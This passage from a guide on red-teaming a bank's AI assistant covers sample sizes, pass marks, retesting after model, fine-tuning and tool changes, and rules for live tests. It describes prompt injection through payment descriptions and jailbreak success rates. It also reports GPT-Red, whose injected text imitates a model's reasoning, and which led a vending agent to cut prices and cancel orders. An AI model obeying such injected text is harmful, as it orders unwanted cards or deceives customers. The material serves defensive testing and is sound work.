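The bank's testers might spend the first week trying payment descriptions by hand, changing each one in response to the last reply, because people are better than machines at finding new kinds of attack. When an attack works, a program, which is better at repetition, can generate and send hundreds of variations overnight. *Control 2.20* recommends PyRIT, a Microsoft tool for this purpose, and a library of attacks drawn from public catalogues. It adds abuses specific to finance, such as coaxing a system into revealing market-moving information or recommending an unsuitable investment.

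Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, report that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. However, one used ChatGPT to rewrite a single piece of misinformation in many ways, and his whole team adopted the method. The complaints may be out of date because models have improved a great deal since then.

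FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) warns that faults that appear at random may go undiagnosed. It is better to repeat an attack at the production settings than to lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its replies vary. A lower temperature makes results easier to reproduce, but the tester is then testing a system that no customer will use.

The team also has to decide which attempts succeeded. The stand-in service's log shows whether a card was ordered. A person or a second AI model has to read each reply to decide whether it is misleading, and either can make mistakes. The team should check a sample by hand to estimate how many successes the reviewer misses. This stage produces a log of every attempt, with the full input, the reply, any tool the assistant used, the version of each component and the outcome.

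### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the developers rewrite the assistant's instructions to stop text injected into a payment description from making it order cards, and the next 300 attempts all fail. The risk may still not be zero, because an attack that rarely works could fail 300 times in a row.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

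(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 failures and no successes, the bound is about 1%. If the true success rate were higher than that, the chance of 300 straight failures would be less than 5%.

An upper bound of 1% sounds reassuring until one considers how many attempts a criminal can make. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, comfortably inside the bound. A criminal who sends one payment to each of 200 customers, all of whom then ask about their transactions, has a chance of at least one success of

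1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

At two cents a payment, this costs him €4. The table compares his chances with those of the bank's test.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 300 test attempts all fail | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 5% | 87% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 98% |

A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would therefore pass the bank's test about one time in five, and would then probably fail against the first criminal who made 200 attempts.

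The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent, which they seldom are. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten wordings, each sent 30 times. A model that ignores a particular instruction once will probably ignore it again. If each wording always gave the same result, the team would have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would be 26%.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use a rough correction that replaces *n* with

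*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of attempts per wording and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same wording, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. With *m* = 30 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 attempts are worth about 77, and the bound rises to roughly 4%.

Three hundred different wordings sent once each are therefore much better evidence than ten wordings sent 30 times each. They are better still if several people write them in several languages, because one author's ideas tend to resemble each other. Repeating a single message also limits an attacker, whose chance of success falls below 63%, but he can vary his messages and learn from each failure.

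### A pass mark for each harm

The Financial Stability Board prefers firms to set thresholds before they see results, where possible. In the week of a launch, a 2% attack success rate can seem acceptable to people who would have rejected it a month earlier.

A sensible pass mark is based on the potential harm and the number of attempts an attacker could make. Suppose the bank will tolerate at most a 5% chance that 200 attempts produce any unwanted card orders. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.026%. By the rule of three, showing this would take roughly 11,700 independent attempts with no successes. A program could send that many messages in a weekend, but they could not all be independent.

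For the most serious harms, testing the model will rarely provide enough assurance, so the bank needs a control outside the model. If the card service processes an order only after the customer presses a button, the testers can concentrate on trying to get an order through without the button. An ordinary software rule gives the same answer every time, so the testers will learn more from reading the code and making a few dozen well-chosen attempts than from thousands of chats.

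The bank might settle on the following marks. The figures are invented, and another bank could reasonably choose stricter ones.

| Harm | Pass mark | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misstates a fee, which the bank can refund | Upper bound of 3% | 100 independent attempts, no success |
| It shows a criminal's message as the bank's own | Upper bound of 0.5% | 600 independent attempts, no success |
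| It orders a card the customer did not request | No order without the button | Code review and direct attacks on the card service |
| It shows another customer's data | No access, whatever the model requests | Code review and direct attacks on the access rule |

*Control 2.20* instead allows a release if the system's "defence rate", the share of attacks it resists, reaches a threshold that depends on the kind of system. A single average can mislead. If a system resists 99% of 1,000 attacks, the ten that succeeded might have caused only minor lapses in tone, or they might all have used one method of ordering cards that worked every time it was tried.

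The plan should also set the number of attempts in advance, because testers who keep going until the upper bound looks low enough will pass systems that ought to fail. If one attempt in 300 succeeds, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and keeping it at 1% would have required about 475 attempts with only that one success. A judge that misses successes also makes the bound too low. If it detects only 80% of them, a measured bound of 1% means a true bound of 1.25%.

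### From the report to the release decision

The report lists the findings in order of severity and states which pass marks the system met. It should also name the scenarios that the team had no time to test. *Control 2.20* allows 24 hours to fix or contain a critical fault, seven days for a high-severity one, 30 days for a medium one and until the next release for a low one. These deadlines suit a system already in use. Before launch, the bank can hold the release until the critical and high-severity faults are fixed.

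Suppose the bank's report contains four findings. The card order triggered by a payment description is rated critical, and displaying a criminal's message as the bank's own is rated high. A wrong deadline for disputing payments is rated medium, and a rude reply in Polish is rated low. The developers add the button, stop sending descriptions to the model unless a question needs them, and correct the deadline. The owner obtains a risk acceptance for the rude reply.

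A retest usually has to be larger than the test that found the fault. If an attack succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts, another 50 attempts after the repair prove little. If the repair only halved the success rate from 6% to 3%, all 50 attempts would still fail 22% of the time. With 300 attempts, the chance that they all fail drops to about one in 10,000. The testers should also try similar attacks, because developers may have blocked the exact wording in the report without fixing the underlying weakness. Successful attacks then go into the regression suite.

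AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that the owner of a material or high-risk system should first demonstrate its limits, controls, tests and remaining risk. Independent validation would follow, and then a documented release decision by someone accountable for it. The proposal is sensible, though AIUC has a business interest in formal assurance.

The Financial Stability Board mentions staged approvals, in which a pilot comes before full deployment. For example, whoever has the authority to block the release could let 500 employees use the assistant for four weeks with the card tool switched off, and add the tool only after the retest. The written decision should identify the model version, instructions, filters and tools that the testers attacked. Without these details, nobody can later tell whether the bank released the system it tested.

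### When the test comes last

Critics object that a test at the end of a project becomes a formality, because by then the firm has announced a release date, spent most of the budget and promised the product to its board. The firm will fix small faults but put off faults in the basic design until the next version. FINOS's *Governance as Code* lists this among the usual pitfalls, noting that serious findings mean costly redesign when risk staff arrive after the architecture is set.

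Ren and colleagues give the best account of how this happens. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. They recruited them through professional and social networks, then through referrals. Most worked for technology companies, and five were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience, and the average age was 26. The researchers used two early interviews to refine their questions. They then coded the transcripts for recurring themes and identified three patterns.

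One study of red teaming describes organisational resistance to the practice. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before public release. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another team found that it could pause the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not repair the fault because it lay in the architecture.

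The second pattern is inertia, in which testers who work closely with developers come to think like them. One participant said that colleagues who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for faults where they expected to find them, and became less inventive. Another participant's manager told them to avoid any attack already documented online, on the assumption that engineers would have fixed it. That assumption is a poor reason to skip such a test, since running it takes only a minute.

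Ren and colleagues call the third pattern "mediocracy", meaning doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One participant tested a government chatbot against a list of four or five thousand forbidden terms. An engineer at an online retailer said that on AI safety, the firm would not be the least compliant but would "aim to be the second least".

None of the participants worked for a bank, and interviews cannot show how many faults the three patterns caused testers to miss. Resistance may be weaker in a firm whose supervisor can ask to read the test report. Mediocracy could easily be worse in such a firm, since regulated firms have more minimum standards to meet and more practice at meeting them exactly.

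The researchers mainly recommend involving the red team throughout development, starting with the early design. For the bank assistant, a tester could attend two design meetings and ask what each data source and tool is for, before any code depended on the answer. This addresses the complaint about cost well, but the researchers did not test it, and their findings on inertia are a reason for caution. A tester who helped design the assistant will know its defences intimately and may be reluctant to find fault with them.

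A bank can avoid most of this by using different people at each stage. One tester joins at design and writes the first threat model, and two others, who took no part in the design, attack the finished system. A team that cannot spare three people could borrow an attacker from another department or hire one for the final week.

Joining early also lets the team add its pass criteria and test dates to the project plan before anyone has committed to a launch date. The plan might allow three weeks for testing and two more for fixes and a retest. Managers who schedule testing to end on a Friday and the launch for the following Monday are assuming that the test will find nothing serious.

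## Testing again after a material change

A red-team result describes one configuration of a model, its instructions, and the tools, data sources and filters around it. If the bank assistant withstood 300 attacks in May and the supplier replaced its model in June, the May result describes a system that customers no longer use. A test triggered by the change replaces that result as soon as it is out of date.

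In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, Certavixx Technologies proposes that firms define in advance the events that invalidate an earlier conclusion, such as a new tool, a new vendor or a different group of users. Testing after a change is also efficient, because testers know what differs, have old results to compare with, and can concentrate on the part most likely to have gone wrong.

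All this assumes that ordinary changes alter how a system behaves under attack. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured whether they do.

### What new model versions do to safety

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attacking AI model tried two methods on each request. The first repeatedly rewrote the request based on the target's replies, pursuing the most promising versions. The second reworded the request only once, to make it more persuasive. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

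| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 (newest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Repeated rewriting | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Cybersecurity requests, both methods | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child-safety requests, both methods | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |

Fable 5 was much harder to break than Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, was easier to break than either. A firm that switched from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 because the version number was higher would have become about eighteen times as vulnerable to a single persuasive message.

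Part of that increase may come from the attacker, since Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. But a stronger attacker should have raised every figure, and success on child-safety requests under repeated rewriting almost halved. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its exact size. The models' response rates also differed. Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of the attempts and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%, which accounts for much of the gap under repeated rewriting but hardly any of it under persuasion. Staff at Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, say the big laboratories have been releasing more permissive models over time. This suits customers who dislike needless refusals, but it also helps attackers.

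Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found a similar zigzag across four generations of Google's Gemma models. A program evolved attacks against each model by mutating the ones that came closest to producing a harmful answer. Of the resulting attacks, 21.3% succeeded against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Mitra did only three runs per model, so the paper claims no statistical significance, and a larger AI judge confirmed only 74% of the harmful verdicts it rechecked. Still, every run against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

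Models may well be getting safer over time. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 attack methods against 12 Llama and GPT models, and success generally fell in the newer ones. But a bank has to decide about one release at a time, and any release can be less safe than the one before it. The evidence is also thin, because most studies measure models at a single point in time, as *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out, and Franco tested models without the filters a deploying firm would add.

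### Fine-tuning and new tools

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a firm's own examples. Researchers have known since 2023 that even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, according to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that 100 ordinary examples were enough. Attacks succeeded more than 52% of the time in every condition, including when the 100 examples were chosen to conflict least with the model's safety training.

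Ordinary use may not reveal the damage from fine-tuning. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, found that harmful output returned after fine-tuning, while quality often held steady or improved. If the bank trained its assistant on polite replies from its best staff, customers might prefer the result, but the red team might find it much easier to break.

A new tool gives a system more ways to do harm and can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) sent the same harmful requests to eight models with and without tools. In ordinary chat, seven of the eight refused at least 89% of the time. When the researchers showed the models some tools but told them to answer in words, refusal rates were 8.5 to 54.5 percentage points lower than in chat. When they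 told the models to use the tools, the rates were 15.5 to 84.4 points lower than in chat. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest drop, from refusing 94% of requests to fewer than 10%. The researchers used an AI judge to score chat replies but a program to detect harmful tool calls, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first in plain chat and then with tools such as a wire transfer. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call. The requests in the second test also named the tools, and this difference in wording probably explains some of the gap.

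In the same experiment, changing the instructions also changed how often models made unsafe calls. With neutral instructions, Mistral-7B made an unsafe call on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat. Instructions that encouraged efficient tool use raised this to 49%. A safety reminder cut the rate from 37% to 11% in Llama-3.1-70B but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral-7B, so a reminder that works well for one model may do little for another.

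Most of these models are small, but stronger ones are affected too. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate of failing to refuse from 13.6% to 18.1%. All three studies concern users who openly ask for something harmful, whereas the bank worries more about instructions hidden in a payment description, so their percentages do not apply to the bank's assistant. The studies still give its testers good reason not to assume that an old result holds after the assistant gains a new tool.

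### Which changes call for a test

It is hard to decide which changes are material because often only a test can show whether earlier results still hold. Three questions from the European Commission's draft guidance on software updates, which Schnurr (2026) recommends as a model for AI in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, can help a team decide. They are whether the update opens a new route for attack, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it changes how likely or how harmful a known risk is. These questions suit a red team well because the Commission wrote them for a cybersecurity law.

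The table shows how they apply to a high-tier system such as the bank assistant. A full exercise here repeats the pre-release testing steps, from threat model to retest, for every harm the change could affect.

| Change | What could break | Testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Resistance to attack; obedience to the existing instructions; the details the model passes to tools | Regression suite and some new attacks for a minor version; full exercise for a new generation or supplier |
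| Fine-tuning | Refusals, including on subjects the examples never mention | Full exercise |
| System instructions | A rule that used to stop an attack may lose its force when the text around it changes | Regression suite after every edit; full exercise after a rewrite |
| Tools | New harms; fewer refusals elsewhere | Full exercise for the new tool, regression suite for the rest |
| Permissions | An old fault may do more damage | None if the bank only removes access; full exercise if it adds any |
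| Data sources | New people may be able to plant instructions | None for new content from the same authors in the same format; full exercise if outsiders can write to the source |
| Filters | Attacks that the old filter blocked may get through | Regression suite, plus new attacks written to evade the new filter |
| Users | New languages, motives and vulnerabilities | None for more customers of the same kind; new attacks for a new group |
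| Purpose | The list of harms and the risk tier may both be wrong | Full exercise, after the firm has set the tier again |

A change in permissions is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the bank lets the assistant read joint accounts as well as individual ones. The model behaves as before and every old test gives the same result, but a successful attack now exposes two people's finances. According to Morrison Foerster, under the OCC's framework a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tool access as part of what an attacker can target.

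Whether a change to a data source calls for a new test depends on who can write to that source. A bank may update its AI assistant's fee sheet every week without involving the red team, provided the same few staff write it. Adding customer reviews would call for a new test, because anyone with an account could then put text in front of the model.

### How the EU and the US medical regulator define it

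Under the EU AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change to a high-risk system that was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the law's requirements). The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Schnurr explains that the law treats the modified system as a new one, which needs a new assessment, and that a customer firm that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

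These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. For AI built into regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The bank assistant is probably not on the high-risk list, but a model that decides who gets a loan would be.

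High-risk systems already on the market at the relevant date will have to meet the new requirements only if their design changes substantially afterwards. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the law does not define "substantial" for this purpose. A bank with an old credit model will therefore have a reason to describe every change as minor, or to put off improving the model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer get specified changes approved in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits a change control plan with its application for the device. The plan describes each intended change, the method for developing and testing it, and its likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those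 changes without a new application for each. Other changes still need a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

Both regimes are more lenient about changes that were anticipated, which is sensible for paperwork but can mislead a red team. In one of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of a recruitment system replaces the underlying language model. Whether this change is substantial depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated it, but an attack that works on the new model will work whether or not the replacement was planned. A bank can plan to replace a model, but it cannot describe in advance how its supplier's unfinished model will behave, so its definition of a material change has to be wider than the legal one.

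The FDA's format is still worth copying for routine changes. The bank's plan might allow the fees department to replace a fee sheet without asking anyone, provided the file keeps its format, only three named people can edit it, and the assistant then answers 20 standard questions correctly. A sheet that failed any of these conditions would go to the red team.

### The bank assistant gets a new model

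Suppose the supplier announces that it will retire the model behind the bank's assistant. When the model is replaced, the retail department also wants to add a refund tool that lets the assistant return a fee of up to €25 to the customer's own account.

*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes simultaneous changes to the model and its instructions as the riskiest kind and recommends changing one thing at a time. The same advice applies when a tool changes. The bank's testers therefore start with the new model and leave everything else unchanged.

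Their regression suite contains 300 attacks that try to make the assistant write something rude, false or misleading. Six of these work against the old model, and all six produce the rude replies for which the owner already has a risk acceptance. Fifteen work against the new model.

| | Works on new model | Fails on new model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on old model | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Fails on old model | 12 | 282 | 294 |
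| Total | 15 | 285 | 300 |

The rise from 6 to 15 could be luck, since the model's replies vary. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing paired results, deals with this by ignoring the 285 attacks that gave the same result on both models. The other 15 changed: 3 stopped working and 12 started. If the two models were equally vulnerable, each of these changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 3 or fewer heads in 15 tosses is

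(1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 576 / 32,768 ≈ 1.8%.

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a *p*-value of about 0.035. The new model is probably more vulnerable. If the testers had treated the two rounds as unrelated samples of 300, the corresponding exact test would have given about 0.07. Tracking whether each attack succeeded in each round therefore makes the comparison more sensitive without requiring more attacks.

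The result is still fragile. If one attack had gone the other way, making the split 4 to 11, the *p*-value would have been 0.12. If ten of the 12 new successes are rewordings of one trick, the testers should report those ten as one new weakness. A high *p*-value also does not mean that a new model is safe. When the outcomes of five or fewer attacks change, the test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.06, even if every change is for the worse.

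The *p*-value also does not determine whether the bank can release the new model. Suppose ten of the 12 new successes are further rude replies and the other two display a criminal's message as the bank's own. The bank's pass mark for that second harm is zero successes in 600 attempts, so those two would block the release even if the total number of successes had fallen.

### What old attacks miss

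Badagi and colleagues recommend that a regression suite include inputs at the edge of what the system should handle, hostile inputs, and inputs that caused failures the developers have since fixed, because a new model may respond to those fixes differently.

The suite should also keep attacks that failed. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time, and the team keeps it because it worked in the first test. It has a 70% chance of failing on the next run, even if nobody has changed anything. A suite made up only of past successes will therefore make almost any new version look safer. To avoid this, the team should keep the whole original set, including the failures, and run it against the old and new versions on the same day.

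Even a well-made suite reveals little about new weaknesses. When Mitra took the attacks evolved against Gemma 3 and replayed them on Gemma 4, only 2.4% succeeded, while attacks evolved against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time. A team that relied on the replay would have underestimated the attack success rate by a factor of five. Some of that gap was inevitable because the program had selected each attack for its effect on the original target, but a bank's suite has the same bias. After a change of model, the testers should spend at least a day or two inventing new attacks.

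The 300 old attacks do not test the refund tool. None of them includes a request for a refund or has a success condition that involves one, so the assistant could resist all of them and still give a €25 refund to anyone who asked twice.

The tool also changes who might attack. In the original threat model, the signed-in customer was mainly someone who might want another person's data. With the tool, a customer can also make money by deceiving the assistant about their own account. They might claim that an employee had promised the refund, ask for the same fee back in two chats, or describe an ordinary purchase as a fee. If one such trick spread on a forum and 4,000 customers used it once each, the bank would lose €100,000.

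The testers need new scenarios for all of this, and the refund service needs its own rules. The service should check that the bank charged the fee and has not already returned it, whatever the model requests. Once the tool passes, the testers run the original 300 attacks a third time with the refund tool switched on, because Rodríguez and colleagues found that just having a tool available can make a model refuse less. Without the separate run on the new model alone, the testers could not tell whether the model or the tool had caused any new failures.

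### Small changes and unannounced ones

Suppose the bank edits the assistant's instructions eight times in a year, and each edit raises the attack success rate by half a percentage point, from 2% at release to 6%. In a suite of 300 attacks, each edit adds only one or two successes, too few to detect by comparing the new version with the previous one. Comparing the version after the eighth edit with the release version would show a rise from 6 successes to 18. The testers should therefore compare every new version with the last one that went through a full exercise. They could also require a full exercise after, say, ten smaller changes, however trivial each one seemed.

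Some changes happen outside the system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A routine update to the first could make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed it. The bank assistant has a similar dependency, because staff review a card order only when an older model gives it a high fraud score. If the fraud department recalibrates that model so that fewer orders score highly, staff will review less of the assistant's work. The AI inventory should record such dependencies so that the assistant's owner is told when the fraud model changes.

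Suppliers are harder to keep track of because they may update a model without notice. According to Badagi and colleagues, they also retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. The first defence is version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of the model instead of the newest. Pinning lets the bank choose when to change versions, but only until the supplier retires the pinned one. The contract should therefore guarantee notice and a period when the old and new versions are both available, because the paired comparison needs both.

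The second defence is a small test that runs every day. Badagi and colleagues suggest flagging any prompt whose score falls by more than 5% in a week. Prompts that succeed about half the time are the most informative for testing resistance to attack, since a change in the model can raise or lower the count. The bank can find some by running its test copy with the filters off. If it sends 100 such prompts a day, about 50 should succeed, and chance alone would produce a count of 35 or fewer, or 65 or more, about once in nine months. Such a count would be a good reason to run the whole suite that afternoon and telephone the supplier.

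### Records that link a result to a version

The bank can make these comparisons only if it knows exactly what it tested. It should number every version of the instructions, filters, tool descriptions and permission rules, and keep the old versions.

For each test, the team then saves a single configuration record containing the model's dated name, the version numbers of everything around it, the temperature setting, and the date of the data the assistant could read. A program can turn the record into a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Every result in the test log carries its code, as does the live system. An auditor can compare the two codes to check whether a report from 20 May covers the assistant that customers are using in October.

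The record omits anything the supplier does not disclose. If the supplier changes its hidden instructions, the bank's code stays the same, so matching codes show only that the bank has changed nothing. The team should therefore store the time of each test and the supplier's full response, which may later help to date a change.

### Keeping up with delivery

Software teams change their products so often that testing every change could stop a firm from releasing anything. Suppose the bank makes 120 changes to the assistant in a year. If each one needed two testers for three weeks, as the original release did, the work would take 3,600 tester-days, or more than 16 people working full time on one chatbot.

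Sorting the changes by how much testing they need greatly reduces the testing workload. Perhaps 80 need no red-team test, because they replace a fee sheet or remove a permission. Another 34 need only the regression suite, which runs overnight and takes someone half a day to review. Four need a week of one tester's time, and two need the full three weeks with two testers. The total is 97 tester-days, less than half of one person's working year.

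Matching the amount of testing to the change works only if people classify changes honestly, so it is better to have a program compare the old and new configuration records and set the minimum test. For example, if the list of tools has grown, the program requires a full exercise. The owner can ask for more testing than the program requires, but only someone outside the project can approve less.

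Delaying a repair until it has been tested leaves the fault in place. If developers discover on a Friday that a filter lets through other customers' data, the bank should install the corrected filter at once and run the regression suite over the weekend. This exception should cover only changes that add no tools, permissions or data sources. The developers should also keep the previous version ready, with the account lookup switched off, in case the repair is worse than the fault.

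## Testing systems in use at set intervals

Retesting after a change happens only if someone notices the change. A system can also become less safe while its configuration stays the same, which is the best argument for testing it on a schedule.

Systems in use need retesting at set intervals partly because attacks improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack in which the injected text imitates the target model's private reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion. An early version of GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained for its own use, found the technique. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had already released. Suppose a bank had tested an assistant built on GPT-5.1 before anyone knew of this attack. Even if the test results were excellent and the bank had changed nothing since, anyone who learned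 the technique could probably have steered the assistant, unless the bank's filters happened to catch the attack.

The way people use a system also changes over time. When the bank assistant went live, perhaps 1% of its conversations were in Polish, and the owner obtained a risk acceptance for the rude reply in that language. Six months later, after a community website had recommended the app, the share was 9%. Customers had also begun to paste in letters from debt collectors and ask what to do, which no tester had tried. The configuration record was unchanged, and usage never changed enough in a single day for anyone to call the change material. But the rude reply was now much more common than when the bank accepted the risk.

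Suppliers and developers also fail to report some changes. A developer in a hurry may widen a permission and forget to update the inventory, and the small daily test described in the previous section would not reveal this change.

Testers who repeat the same attacks will probably get the same results, so a review's value depends on what they do differently.

### What a review adds to the release test

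The invented bank gives one tester three weeks to review its assistant.

| Part of the review | Days | What the tester might find |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the live system with the AI inventory | 1 | The assistant reads 365 days of transactions; the inventory says 90 |
| Check that old fixes still hold | 2 | Card orders from the new tablet app skip the confirmation button |
| Read incident and complaint records | 2 | Eleven customers rang a false phone number that the assistant gave them |
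| Update the attack library and attack the system | 7 | A payment description that imitates the model's reasoning gets past the filter |
| Reconsider the risk tier and write the report | 3 | The tier stays high, but the risk acceptance for Polish needs a new decision |

The tester should take the configuration from the running system rather than from its owner, who will tend to describe the version they approved. The tester should also check invoices from model suppliers for systems missing from the inventory, because departments pay for chatbots even when they forget to register them.

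To check old fixes, the tester reruns the regression suite and also looks for every route to the card service and tries each one. The confirmation button that testers required in the phone app may still work there but be missing from an app built since.

Customers who complain usually describe the harm, such as a card that stopped working or the app telling them to ring a number, and seldom mention prompt injection. So the tester has to search for harms like these and then read the conversations behind them. The log of messages that the filters blocked is also useful because it contains attacks that real people have tried on this bank.

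The Gemma results in the previous section showed that testing with old attacks can understate the present risk, and results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 show the same. In *GPT-Red*, the technical paper on OpenAI's attacking model of the same name, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 with attacks that human competitors had written for a 2025 contest, and it resisted all of them. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, OpenAI reported a success rate "below 4%", which is low but could still be enough for a criminal who can make 200 attempts.

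New attacks also have to suit the system. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that testing a banking chatbot, for example, with prompts from outside banking can produce a misleading attack success rate. Under *Control 2.20*, the firm should also check ordinary answers, using at least 100 typical questions with reference answers for each customer-facing agent and refreshing them every quarter.

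A system's risk tier may need to change even if the testers find no fault. An assistant that began with 20,000 customers may now serve 900,000, and the bank may have closed the call centre that was once the fallback. A tier can also go down. If staff have almost stopped using a medium-risk tool that sorts letters, moving it to the low tier frees time to test more dangerous systems.

An owner who knows that the review starts on 20 November can tidy up the permissions the day before. The red team could instead announce a four-week window and copy the configuration on a day it chooses.

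### Attacking a system that customers are using

Some of these checks need the live system because a test copy may not have the fault, as with the tablet app that skips the button. But a mistake in a live test can hurt customers, so the team needs stricter rules for live tests than for tests before release.

A detailed model comes from cybersecurity, where the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how financial firms should run threat-led tests on live systems. A small control team inside the firm manages the test and assesses the risks beforehand, such as interrupted services, corrupted data or incomplete restoration. Testers may not destroy equipment without authority, make uncontrolled changes, deliberately interrupt critical functions or go outside the agreed scope. Their procedures must include kill switches tied to the scope and the end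 date. After the test, they remove any malware they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

For the bank assistant, the testers could use 20 accounts held by named employees who have agreed to take part, with €50 in each and the bank's own office as the delivery address. Banks generally have to verify who their customers are, so accounts for invented people would create a compliance problem. The card service would accept at most five orders a day from these accounts. The team would test during office hours, with a developer ready to switch off the card tool.

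The plan should list the conditions that end the test. The testers stop at once if they see data from an account outside the 20, if any other customer's card is blocked, or if the assistant slows down noticeably for the public. They report the first two as real incidents, even though a test caused them.

Under the EU rules, the staff who defend the firm do not know about the test, because people who expect an attack are more alert. If they detect it and raise the alarm, the control team limits how far the alarm escalates. A bank needs this secrecy only when it wants to find out whether its monitoring works. For an ordinary review, telling the fraud department which accounts are involved is simpler. Even in a secret test, one senior person in that department should know, or the bank may report its own testers to the police.

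The supplier also has to agree to the testing, and the bank should get that permission in writing. Ofcom notes that some model developers prohibit outside red teaming and may suspend the accounts of people who do it. The bank should use a separate supplier account for its test copy, because every customer would lose the service if the supplier suspended the account that the live assistant uses.

For example, OpenAI used a copy first when it tested an AI agent that set prices and took orders for an office vending machine. GPT-Red practised on a simulation that closely resembled the real agent, then used what it had learned on the live one. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. A bank that repeats the last attack should use a second test account as the other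 customer.

| Attack on the bank assistant | Where to run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 automated variations of a payment description | Copy | The volume could slow the service and flood the fraud department with alerts |
| An instruction hidden in a help article | Copy | A live article would reach every customer |
| A request for another customer's balance | Copy first, then live between two test accounts | The live access rule may differ from the copied one |
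| A card order without the confirmation button | Live | The real card service may behave differently from the stand-in |
| An attack meant to trigger an alert | Live | Nobody monitors the copy |

When the test ends, the team cancels the card orders, restores blocked cards and checks that nothing it planted remains. It should also mark the test payments in the bank's records so that the developers don't later retrain the fraud model on them.

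### Sixty exercises a year

Suppose the bank has 12 high-risk systems, 18 medium-risk ones and 30 low-risk ones. It follows the Indian committee's advice and tests the high-risk and medium-risk systems every six months, and tests the low-risk ones only before release. The calendar then requires

(12 + 18) × 2 = 60 exercises a year.

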